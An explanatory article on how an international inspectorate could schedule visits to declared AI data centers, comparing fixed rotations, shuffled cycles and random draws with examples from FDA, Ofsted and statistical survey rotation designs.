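# Inspection cycles for AI data centers: visiting every declared site while the sites and chips change

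## What is an inspection cycle for AI data centers, and who has proposed inspections?

An inspection cycle is a period within which inspectors must visit every site on a list at least once. Here the sites are AI data centers, which are buildings full of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the number of these chips, keep count of them or forbid certain uses. The proposals generally rely on states to report where their chips are, and someone must then check those reports. An inspectorate that cannot visit every site each year must decide which sites to visit first and how long any site can go without a visit.

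### What an inspector checks

A declared site is a data center that a state or operator has reported to the inspectorate. The inspectorate keeps a register, which is a current list of declared sites and the chips reported at each. An entry is accurate if all the reported chips are in the building and no others are. Missing chips may have gone to a buyer abroad or to a hidden facility, while extra chips give the site more computing power than was reported.

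Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a simple version in which international inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a visit step by step for American export controls, though they think the methods could also serve future AI agreements. Before the visit, the company hands over its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. On site, the inspectors compare the chip count with the reported number, read the serial numbers of a random sample, and review the operator's equipment records. They photograph what they have checked and write up any discrepancy.

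If inspectors draw that random sample from the serial numbers on the register and ask to see those chips, they can discover that some are missing, but the sample will never include unreported chips in a hall next door. To find unreported chips, inspectors have to pick machines from the racks themselves and look for them on the register. They also need access to the whole building.

Serial numbers can match even when the equipment is fake. Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend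 that inspectors check the people in the room against names submitted in advance, examine the labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment runs. A stronger test is to verify a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically, which takes more time and money.

### What a cycle adds to one year's sample

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but labor-intensive, and would keep it for high-risk exports rather than make it routine. Any inspectorate has a visit budget, the number of site inspections it can make in a year.

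In a hypothetical example, the register holds 400 declared sites and the inspectorate can make 80 visits a year. Visits to any given site would average five years apart.

How much that matters depends on how widespread the cheating is. Suppose the inspectorate draws its 80 sites at random and a visit always exposes a violation. If a state cheats at ten of the 400 sites in the illustration, the year's draw has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it cheats at a single site, the chance is 20 percent. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, apply similar reasoning to computing jobs. When someone splits a large forbidden training project into a thousand small jobs, testing a random share of small jobs is enough to catch the attempt. Random samples are good at finding widespread violations but poor at clearing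 any particular building, which matters if the building is large.

A second year of independent draws reaches fewer new sites than the first, because the inspectorate picks each year's sites at random without regard to earlier visits. In the illustration, about 16 of the second year's 80 visits would go to sites inspected the year before, and about 256 of the 400 sites would still not have been visited.

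An inspection cycle is a rule that every site on the register is due at least one visit within a set period, which is five years in the illustration. After its first visit, a site waits for a repeat visit (any later inspection) until all the others have been visited. The inspectorate can use a fixed rotation, visiting the sites in the same order every cycle, or a shuffled cycle, where it visits each site once per cycle but draws a new order each time.

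A fixed rotation guarantees this coverage but makes visits predictable. In the illustration, the longest gap, meaning the most time the rules allow between two visits to the same site, is five years. The yearly visit chance, meaning the probability that a site receives a visit in the coming year given the time since its last one, falls to zero after a visit and stays there for four years. The operator can work this out as easily as the inspectorate can. Independent draws set no limit on the gap, but they keep the yearly visit chance at 20 percent for every site, including one that inspectors left last week.

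The register also changes during an inspection cycle. Operators open, enlarge and close sites. They replace installed AI chips with newer ones, which is called chip refresh, so a site's chip count can go out of date even if its address stays the same.

### How often the proposals would send inspectors

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes continuous verification instead of an inspection cycle. The United States and China would lead a coalition to hold off AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, states would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity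 and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. They would also accept "continuous on-site verification" at the declared clusters, which may include in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use.

The draft is this demanding because it governs what chips do as well as where they are. It prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in 1.2 days. An inspector who visits once every five years can count the chips but cannot tell what they computed between visits. An inspection cycle therefore suits an agreement that limits or counts chips, while an agreement about how chips are used needs continuous on-site monitoring.

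The draft has two further provisions that resemble a visiting schedule. One is the challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site based on credible information about dangerous AI activities. States may conduct at most 20 a year in any one member's territory. Each needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. If all 400 sites in the illustration were in one country, 20 visits a year would take 20 years to cover them, even if the council approved every request. The other is a mention of "regular facility inspections" in the appendix on locating chips, as part of the long-run effort after states have registered their clusters. The appendix gives no interval for these inspections, and the draft has no rule on when inspectors must return to a site.

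*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes on-site inspections as a supplement to remote monitoring. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit a site in response to an anomaly or a state's request, or make "routine visits to top-tier facilities". The proposal follows a pattern in arms control. Using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, the three researchers found that inspectors who belong to an international organization use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states send to each other.

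Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say how often routine visits should happen or what puts a facility in the top tier. A site below that tier could go unvisited indefinitely if it produces no anomaly and no state complains about it. A cycle would ensure that inspectors eventually visit such a site, which would help if the monitoring network misses something. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect inspection protocols to need continuous revision, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. With an average of five years between visits, as in the illustration, inspectors could return to a site with a procedure quite unlike the one they used before.

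Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely even less on visits in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Periodic site inspection is not one of them. The layers that depend on staff and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centers can often substitute for verification technology that is not yet ready. If so, the case for regular visits is strongest in the early years of an agreement.

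Harack and colleagues observe that verification tends to start from declared sites, because there are only so many of them and each declaration makes a concrete claim that someone can test. Computing power is also finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less a state can be hiding. For an agreement about chips, it would be very useful to inspect data centers and find every chip in its declared place. However, armed forces that regard AI chips as crucial to their power will not want the other side to know where all of them are. Harack and colleagues explore hardware that would allow strict monitoring while concealing its own location. An inspection cycle cannot conceal locations in this way, because inspectors need to know where to go.

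Avellar and Grunewald describe the visit in detail, but they don't set an interval between inspections either. Their inspections could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on risk and the company's compliance history.

### When an inspectorate needs a cycle

Sites with permanent inspectors do not need an inspection cycle. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. A large budget of visits also removes most of the difficulty of scheduling. By Andersson Sundén and colleagues' figures, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of more than two per facility. Choosing a schedule becomes hard only when sites outnumber visits, as in the illustration, which has one visit a year for every five sites.

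Which side AI data centers would fall on depends largely on the size below which the agreement ignores a site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centers. Harack and colleagues make the same assumption in their analysis. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover clusters far smaller than 5,000 chips.

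The alternative is to have fewer sites. Under the draft agreement, states may not spread chips across so many sites that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and the coalition's technical body can demand further consolidation. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would move into a manageable number of secure facilities. Scher and colleagues note that the vast majority of AI chips are already in relatively few buildings, so this may be less drastic than it sounds. If consolidation works, states can monitor every site permanently and will have little need for an inspection cycle. If it only partly works, they seem more likely to monitor the largest sites continuously and inspect the many small ones in a cycle.

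### The law at the end of 2026

An international inspectorate for AI data centers is still a proposal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open whether states could ever conclude such a treaty. The closest system in force is US export control, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

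Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspection as an established tool of export control, though BIS has little money and staff for it. BIS also lacks the register that an inspection cycle needs. Its records show cumulative shipments, while an inspector needs the current inventory of each building. Avellar and Grunewald pointed to the Data Center Validated End-User program as a model for better records, since its members had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. A new rule abolished that program in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

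The same rule, in force since 19 November, deals with companies that rent computing power abroad. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals the output of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, and a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license. Recipients with US headquarters are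 exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These licensing, record-keeping and reporting duties give the US government more information about who uses the chips, but they do not set up a round of visits to check that the chips are there. The terms may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

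Other measures also rely on information gathered remotely. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to carry a means of verifying their location. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Such disclosures could supply the entries for a register, but a duty to disclose does not by itself give inspectors access to a site.

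## How long does it take to visit every site?

In the illustration, a fixed rotation or a shuffled cycle reaches all 400 sites in five years, while independent draws take far longer. The times given here assume a register that does not change, which makes the difference easier to see. In practice, new sites would lengthen most of them.

### Coverage under independent draws

If the inspectorate draws a fraction f of the register each year and the draws are independent, the probability that a given site is never drawn in t years is (1 − f)<sup>t</sup>. This is also the expected share of the register still unvisited after t years. In the illustration f is 0.2, so the expected share after five years is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent, which is about 131 sites. About 43 remain after ten years and between four and five after twenty. The expected number does not fall below one until year 27, when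 inspectors have already made 2,160 visits, an average of more than five per site.

Even then, there may be a site that nobody has visited. Covering every site by random draws is a form of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys cereal boxes, each containing one random coupon, until the set is complete. Berend and Sher (2026), in *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem*, study a version in which each purchase brings a packet of different coupons, much as each year's draw brings 80 different sites. They show that when every packet holds a fixed share c of the n coupons, the number still missing after t packets approximately follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare events) with mean n(1 − c)<sup>t</sup>. In the illustration, that mean is 0.97 after 27 years, which leaves a 62 percent chance that at least one site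 has never been visited. Their formula for the average time to a full set gives about 30 years, but an inspectorate would need 41 years to be 95 percent sure of having visited every site.

The main term in that formula is the logarithm of n to the base 1/(1 − c). Doubling both the length of the register and the visit budget would therefore add only about three years. The delay depends mainly on the share of sites that inspectors can visit each year.

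### Gaps under fixed rotation and shuffled cycles

American foresters have used a fixed rotation like the one in the illustration. *The Southern Annual Forest Inventory System* (Reams and Van Deusen, 1999) describes a system that divides its sample plots into five panels. Crews measure one panel a year and return to the first after year five, so the gap between visits to a plot is always exactly five years.

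A shuffled cycle also covers the register in five years. Engineers who train machine-learning models face the same choice when they order their data. *Random Reshuffling* (2020) distinguishes drawing a new order for every pass through the data from drawing one order and reusing it. *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) notes that methods of this type guarantee that every data point comes up at least once, which sampling with replacement does not. The guarantee also applies to inspections because a shuffled order still includes every site, though the gains in training speed that interest these researchers have no counterpart there.

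Shuffling makes the gaps between visits vary. If inspectors visit a site in year a of one five-year cycle and year b of the next, the gap is 5 − a + b years. All 25 pairs of a and b are equally likely. One pair gives a gap of one year (a = 5, b = 1), two give two years, five give five years, and one gives nine years (a = 1, b = 5). For a cycle of k years, the probability of a gap of g years is (k − |g − k|)/k<sup>2</sup>, with g running from 1 to 2k − 1. If each site is instead drawn independently each year with probability f, a gap of g years has probability f(1 − f)<sup>g − 1</sup>, with no upper limit on g.

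Share of gaps of each length in the illustration:

| Gap between two visits (years) | Fixed rotation | Shuffled cycle | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 16% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 8% |
| 6 | 0% | 16% | 7% |
| 7 | 0% | 12% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| 9 | 0% | 4% | 3% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 0% | 13% |

All three schedules have an average gap of five years, but they differ in how out of date the inspectorate's knowledge is, because a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. On a random date, the last visit to a site was on average 2.5 years earlier under fixed rotation, 2.9 years under a shuffled cycle and 4.5 years under independent draws.

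In a shuffled five-year cycle, 40 percent of the gaps between visits are longer than five years. The table counts gaps in whole years, but a site that inspectors visit in the first week of one cycle and the last week of the next waits almost ten years. Negotiators who write "once every five years" into an agreement may mean a gap of at most five years, which a five-year shuffled cycle does not guarantee. To keep every gap to five years or less, counted in whole years, the inspectorate would have to shuffle within three-year cycles. In the illustration, that takes about 134 visits a year instead of 80.

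### Expected coverage and guaranteed coverage

Expected coverage is an average over all possible draws, whereas guaranteed coverage holds for every draw. More visits improve expected coverage, but under independent draws they never turn it into a guarantee. With the illustration's 400 sites, the inspectorate would have to make 280 visits a year to bring the expected number of unvisited sites below one within five years. Even after those 1,400 visits, there would be about a 60 percent chance that inspectors had missed at least one site, whereas a rotation covers every site in 400 visits.

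Two schedules can give every site the same yearly chance of a visit and take very different times to reach them all. *On a Conjecture on Uniform Group Drawings in the Coupon Collector Problem* (2025) discusses the case where each packet holds half the coupons. The fastest method in that case is to split the set once into two fixed halves and pick between them at random. In the illustration, inspectors could similarly divide the register once into five fixed batches of 80 and draw one at random each year. Every site still has a 20 percent chance each year, and the expected number of unvisited sites after five years is still 131. But the average time to visit every site drops from about 30 years to 11.4, because inspectors have only five batches to collect. There is still no limit on how long a batch can go unvisited.

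Official estimates sometimes calculate the time needed to visit every site from the visit rate alone. One example is in *Drug Safety* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was inspecting perhaps 7 percent of foreign drug plants a year, and GAO calculated that it would need more than 13 years to inspect each plant once. GAO noted that this assumes no new plants. It also assumes that inspectors never return to a plant before they have visited all the others. If FDA had instead picked a random 7 percent of plants each year, regardless of earlier visits, 39 percent would have been unvisited after 13 years. FDA's actual selection was even less like taking plants in turn, since most foreign inspections took place because a company had applied to market a new drug. FDA could not tell GAO exactly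 how many foreign plants it had never inspected.

### Unequal selection chances

An inspectorate may want to visit some sites, such as the largest, more often, but when items are drawn at random one at a time, equal chances complete the set fastest. In *Optimization results for a generalized coupon collector problem*, Anceaume, Busnel and colleagues (2015) prove the stronger result that equal chances give the best odds of having collected any given number of different items by any given time. Equal chances also minimize the variance of the completion time, according to *Equal probabilities maximize the expected deficit in the siblings of the coupon* (2026). These proofs cover single draws, but unequal chances also slow completion when sites are drawn in yearly batches.

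Suppose the register in the illustration lists 100 large sites and 300 small ones, and the inspectorate uses its 80 visits each year on 50 large sites and 30 small ones, picked at random. Each year, a large site then has a 50 percent chance of a visit and a small site has a 10 percent chance. After five years, the expected number of unvisited large sites is 100 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about three, and the expected number of unvisited small sites is 300 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 177. The total is about 180, of which 98 percent are small sites, compared with 131 when every site has an equal chance. The expected total falls below one only after 55 years, about twice as long as under equal chances.

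The inspectorate can favor large sites without this delay by running a separate cycle for each group. Fifty visits a year cover the 100 large sites every two years, and 30 visits a year cover the 300 small ones every ten. The budget and the average visit rates are the same as in the unequal draw, but inspectors visit every site within ten years.

FDA's drug inspections had a similar imbalance. In a *Drug Safety* report covering fiscal year 2009, GAO estimated that FDA had inspected about 40 percent of domestic plants that year and 11 percent of foreign ones. Foreign inspections rose from 333 in 2007 to 424 in 2009. But over the same period, the number of foreign plants that FDA might never have inspected grew from 2,133 to 2,394, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive. Those 2,394 plants made up 64 percent of the foreign plants on FDA's list.

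In the extreme case, some sites are exempt from routine inspection, as English schools were by law once the inspectorate Ofsted had graded them outstanding. The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018) found that 1,620 schools had gone six years or more without an inspection by August 2017, and that 296 of the exempt schools had gone at least ten.

### Missed visits and the carry-over rule

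Some planned visits will fail because inspectors fall ill, visas arrive late or budgets shrink. Suppose that 10 percent fail each year in the illustration. Under a fixed rotation, eight of the 80 sites due each year get no visit. If the inspectorate doesn't reschedule them, 40 sites are still unvisited at the end of the cycle, and each waits at least ten years between visits instead of five. If failures are random, about four of those sites will also miss their next turn. If the same sites keep missing visits, perhaps because they are remote or their operators keep making excuses, inspectors may never see them.

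The shuffled cycle does worse when a visit is missed, because the gap between visits to a site can then reach 14 years. With independent draws, missed visits only lower each site's yearly chance of a visit, from 20 to 18 percent. The expected number of unvisited sites after five years then rises from 131 to about 148, and it takes 31 years instead of 27 for that number to fall below one.

A carry-over rule puts each missed site at the front of the next year's list. This still guarantees that inspectors reach every site, but they have to attempt extra visits to meet the five-year deadline. With only 80 attempts a year, 72 succeed and the backlog grows by eight sites a year, so a full round takes 400/72, or about 5.6 years. To complete 80 visits a year, the inspectorate has to attempt about 89, which raises its costs by 11 percent if a failed visit costs as much as a successful one.

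Even with those extra attempts, a site that misses its turn once waits six years, and one that misses twice waits seven. If the agreement sets a longest gap of five years, the inspectorate can schedule visits every four years and keep the fifth for carried-over visits. About 111 attempts would then be needed each year to visit the 100 sites due, 39 percent more than the original budget. Making first attempts early in the year and retrying the failures before it ends would take fewer attempts. Under either plan, a strict limit works only if the retry succeeds, so the inspectorate needs some power over an operator who turns inspectors away twice.

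The forest inventory ran into this problem within a few years. Van Deusen (2002), in *Issues related to panel creep*, reports that fluctuating budgets sometimes kept crews from finishing a panel before the field season ended, which left whole sections of a state unmeasured. He suggests creating extra panels to reduce the effect.

FDA classes an inspection of a drug plant as mandatory if the plant has never had a routine inspection or has gone five years without one. Mandatory inspections that FDA misses carry over to the next year. For fiscal year 2020, FDA listed about 4,200 plants and had the resources for 1,500 inspections. Of these, 450 were mandatory, and the other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest risk scores. FDA officials told GAO that this approach ensured an inspection of every plant at least every five years.

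Then FDA postponed most inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Mandatory visits rose from 30 percent of planned inspections in 2020 to 49 percent in 2021 and more than 80 percent in 2022, so FDA had few visits left for the plants that its model ranked as most dangerous. The backlog outlasted the travel restrictions. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reported that FDA carried out 36 percent fewer drug plant inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had too few investigators. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2024) found that FDA had not returned since before the pandemic to about 2,000 plants, or 42 percent of those it had inspected before May 2019. GAO's *FDA* (2026) reported that staff shortages had reduced FDA's capacity to inspect. An inspectorate that uses a carry-over rule to track overdue visits still needs enough staff to make them.

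A legal deadline does not ensure that inspections happen on time. US law requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food plants at least every three years, but Bloomberg Law reported that the agency missed about 7 percent of the inspections due in fiscal year 2019, 40 percent in 2020 and 49 percent in 2021.

Ofsted came much closer to meeting its legal deadline, although it was also short of inspectors. It completed only 65 percent of its planned inspections in 2015/16 and 84 percent the year after. Yet the National Audit Office found that Ofsted re-inspected 17,460 of the 17,503 non-exempt schools on time between 2012/13 and 2016/17. In 32 of the 43 failures, Ofsted had wrongly treated a school as new after it expanded or merged with another. Ofsted probably met the deadline so often because the law allowed more time than its own target did. The legal limit was five academic years, counted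 from the end of the year of the last inspection, while the target for schools graded good was about three years. When inspectors ran short, the average gap for good primary schools rose to 4.4 years, which missed the target but was within the legal limit.

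## How do statistical surveys rotate their samples?

Statistical offices also work through lists that are too long to cover at once, and they have rules for how long a household or business stays in a sample and when it may return. An inspectorate could borrow much of this method, but with some care, because the offices wrote their rules for respondents who gain little from knowing the schedule.

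### Panels, repeated samples and rotating samples

A survey with a rotating design replaces some of the people or businesses in its sample each round and keeps the rest. Menard (2008), in *Longitudinal research design and analysis*, calls this a revolving panel and gives the US National Crime Victimization Survey as an example. Cantwell, in *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, describes rotation as a compromise between keeping the whole sample, as a panel survey does, and drawing an independent sample each round, as a repeated cross-sectional survey does.

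The US Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, has used the same rotation since July 1953. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey* describes the pattern, known as 4-8-4. Interviewers question a household for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight, and return for four more. A household that starts in January answers from January to April in two successive years and then leaves the sample permanently. The sample of about 60,000 homes consists of eight equal groups, staggered so that every month one group has its first interview, another its second, and so on up to the eighth.

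Each month, the two groups that have just had their fourth and eighth interviews drop out and the other six stay, so 75 percent of the sample is the same from one month to the next. The four groups in their first run of interviews return a year later for their second, so 50 percent of the sample is the same from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the same figures in its notes on the survey's methods.

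In the illustration, drawing sites independently each year corresponds to a repeated cross-sectional survey, and inspecting the same 80 sites every year corresponds to a panel. A fixed rotation replaces the whole sample each year, so no site is repeated until the cycle starts again.

### Why surveys keep some of the same units

Overlap makes it easier to measure change. If two samples contain different sites, the averages will differ partly because some sites are bigger than others. If they contain the same sites, most of that difference cancels out. Let m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> be the average chip counts in the samples of two successive years. The variance of the difference is

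Var(m<sub>2</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) = Var(m<sub>1</sub>) + Var(m<sub>2</sub>) − 2 Cov(m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>).

The last term is the covariance, which measures how far the two averages move together. Wood, in *On the Covariance Between Related Horvitz-Thompson Estimators*, notes that it depends very much on the rotation scheme, since the scheme determines the overlap. For simple random samples of the same size from an unchanging register, the formula becomes

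Var(m<sub>2</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) = (2S<sup>2</sup>/n) × [1 − f − r(v − f)].

Here n is the number of visits a year, f is the share of the register those visits cover, and v is the share of one year's sites that inspectors visit again the next year. S is the standard deviation of chip counts across sites, assumed to be the same in both years, and r is the correlation between sites' counts in the two years. When r is positive, a larger v means a smaller variance.

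Suppose chip counts in the illustration have a standard deviation of 2,000 and a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next. With n = 80 and f = 0.2, the first factor is 100,000. If inspectors visit the same 80 sites in both years, v is 1 and the bracket is 0.08, so the variance is 8,000 and the standard error is its square root, about 89 chips per site. The table shows the results for other amounts of overlap and how long each plan takes to reach all 400 sites.

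| Sites visited in both years | Standard error of the average change (chips per site) | Years until every site has had a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed rotation) | 313 | 5 |
| 16 on average (independent draws) | 283 | about 30 on average |
| 40 (each site stays two years) | 230 | 9 |
| 60 (each site stays four years) | 175 | 17 |
| 80 (panel) | 89 | never |

If the state has added an average of 200 chips per site, or 80,000 in all, only the panel is likely to show the increase clearly, because only in that row is 200 more than twice the standard error. Independent draws would need about 286 visits a year to be as precise. But under the panel design, the other 320 sites are never visited. An inspectorate has to choose between measuring change precisely and covering every site, and coverage seems the better choice for most agreements, because the register already contains the state's own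 figures for every site and the inspectorate's main job is to find out whether each entry is true. An independent estimate of growth would be a useful check on the declared total, but it can't be used to check any particular building.

Unlike inspectors who must visit every declared site, a statistical office usually prioritizes precise estimates over complete coverage. The Current Population Survey must be precise enough that a change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate between two months is statistically significant, but it doesn't need to reach every household in the country.

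### How permanent random numbers work

Many offices control overlap with permanent random numbers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The office gives each unit on its list a random number between 0 and 1, which the unit keeps.
2. It chooses an interval, such as 0 to 0.3. The sample is every unit whose number lies inside.
3. For the next round, it moves the interval to the right by a set distance.
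4. When the interval passes 1, it continues from 0.

The length of the interval sets the size of the sample, and the distance it moves sets how much consecutive samples overlap. The following table shows a separate invented register of ten sites. The interval is 0.3 long and moves by 0.2 a year, so about a third of each year's sites stay in the sample the next year.

| Site | Permanent random number | Year 1 (0 to 0.3) | Year 2 (0.2 to 0.5) | Year 3 (0.4 to 0.7) |
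|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | visit | | |
| B | 0.12 | visit | | |
| C | 0.26 | visit | visit | |
| D | 0.34 | | visit | |
| E | 0.41 | | visit | visit |
| F | 0.58 | | | visit |
| G | 0.63 | | | visit |
| H | 0.77 | | | |
| I | 0.85 | | | |
| J | 0.96 | | | |

In year 4 the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and covers G, H and I. In year 5 it runs from 0.8 to 1, then wraps around to run from 0 to 0.1, and covers I, J and A. By the end of year 5, inspectors have visited all ten sites.

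If the interval moves by its full length each year, consecutive samples don't overlap and the rotation is fixed. In the illustration, an interval of 0.2 that moves by 0.2 a year would contain about 80 sites and return to its starting point after five years. To get a shuffled cycle, the inspectorate would have to give every site a new number at the start of each cycle, so the numbers would no longer be permanent.

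According to Lindblom's *On Precision in Estimates of Change over Time* (2014), most business surveys at Statistics Sweden use permanent random numbers to make successive samples overlap. The same numbers can also keep two surveys from sampling the same business at once, if each survey draws from a separate interval of the numbers.

### Three national systems

The Australian Bureau of Statistics began using its version, synchronised sampling, in 1983. *Synchronised Sampling*, by McKenzie and Gross, explains how it keeps the sample at the right size while businesses open and close. If the interval holds more businesses than the survey needs, its start moves to the right until the number is correct. If it holds too few, its end moves to the right. Neither end moves left, so a business that has just dropped out does not come straight back. To control rotation, the bureau also sets in advance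 how far the start must have moved by each round, which guarantees a limit on how long a business stays in the sample.

The bureau sorts businesses into strata, which are groups by industry and size, and samples each stratum separately. When a business changes stratum, the method treats it as closed in the old one and new in the other, regardless of whether it was in the sample before. This caused trouble in 1999, when the bureau redesigned a survey of engineering construction and replaced 129 strata with 265. Up to 1,628 businesses could have stayed in the sample, but the best available starting points kept only 501. An inspectorate that ran separate cycles for large and small sites would have the same difficulty whenever a small site became a large one. It could avoid most of this difficulty by recording the date of each site's last visit as well as its random number.

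The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gave permanent random numbers to every establishment on its national database, starting with the records for 1995. *Recent Experiences in Survey Coordination and Sample Rotation* (Crankshaw, Kujawa and Stamas) reports that the numbers have 12 decimal places, to avoid duplicates, and stay with an establishment for life. In the early 2000s the database held about 7.5 million establishments. The bureau used the numbers to avoid selecting the same businesses for both its payroll survey and its survey of job openings, but it had not yet begun to rotate either sample.

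Each rotation plan had a drawback. If the starting point moved by a constant distance each year, as in the ten-site example, a business that changed size or industry might leave the sample one year and return the next. If the bureau instead divided businesses into permanent groups and shifted the numbers of one group each year, it would limit how long a business stayed in the sample but would not guarantee a minimum time out of it.

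Signing up a new business also takes much more work than keeping an old one, so from 1998 the payroll survey kept some businesses that were about to leave in place of similar newly drawn ones. Crankshaw and colleagues calculate that a full sample for 2001 would have included 37,726 new units, of which 11,592 could have been swapped in this way. Inspectors may be tempted to make similar swaps, since a repeat visit is probably easier than a first one, but each swap would leave an unvisited site waiting longer.

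Besides a permanent random number, Statistics Netherlands records how many times it has already selected each business. Boonstra and Smeets (2026) describe the office's current method in *A widely applicable sampling method for spreading the survey burden*. The office sorts businesses by this count, then by permanent random number, and takes as many as it needs from the top of the list. The method is meant to spread the work fairly, but it can do so across several surveys only if they use matching strata, which is hard to arrange. Some businesses are also still selected very often.

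Boonstra and Smeets tested a simpler method that keeps no count and uses no permanent random numbers. The office selects the businesses with the lowest random numbers, moves them to the back of the line, and reassigns the numbers in the new order. In simulations of a single repeated survey, this did about as well as the current method. One simulated stratum had the same sampling rate as the illustration, with a fifth of about 100 businesses selected in each of 60 periods. The number of times a business was selected had a standard deviation of 3.2 under independent draws, compared with 0.2 or less under both the simpler method and the current one.

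The simpler method did less well when one of the surveys was a rotating panel. Boonstra and Smeets simulated 1,000 businesses and three surveys, including a panel that replaced about a tenth of its members each period. In the largest stratum, the number of selections per business had a standard deviation of about 5.9 under the simpler method. It was 4.9 when the current method handled each survey separately and 2.3 when it spread the work across all three. They attribute the difference to the fact that rotating numbers don't record how long a business has been in the panel, so one that leaves after ten periods can soon be selected for another survey.

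In the same simulation, the simpler method looks better if the concern is long gaps between selections. No business that stayed in the largest stratum throughout went more than nine periods without being selected. When the current method spread the work across all three surveys, it gave businesses a long rest after a long time in the panel. That is fair to the businesses, but in an inspection schedule it would mean a long period without a visit.

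### Where the comparison with inspections fails

Surveys depend on people's willingness to answer, which is declining. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the survey's response rate fell by roughly 25 percentage points in 15 years, from the low 90s to the upper 60s. Statistical offices therefore try to ask little of each respondent and to be open about what they will ask. Nedyalkova, Qualité and Tillé (2009), in *General framework for the rotation of units in repeated survey sampling*, mention that an office may want to tell businesses how many times it will survey them over a given period. A household gains little from knowing that the interviewer will be back in January, but an operator with undeclared chips who knew the inspection date would know when to move them out.

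Rules that protect respondents can also be unsuitable for inspections. Survey designers limit how long a unit stays in the sample and would like to guarantee it a rest afterwards. Nedyalkova and colleagues propose an algorithm that enforces a minimum time between two selections. An inspectorate needs a maximum time between visits, and a guaranteed rest would give a cheating operator a period when it knew no inspectors would come.

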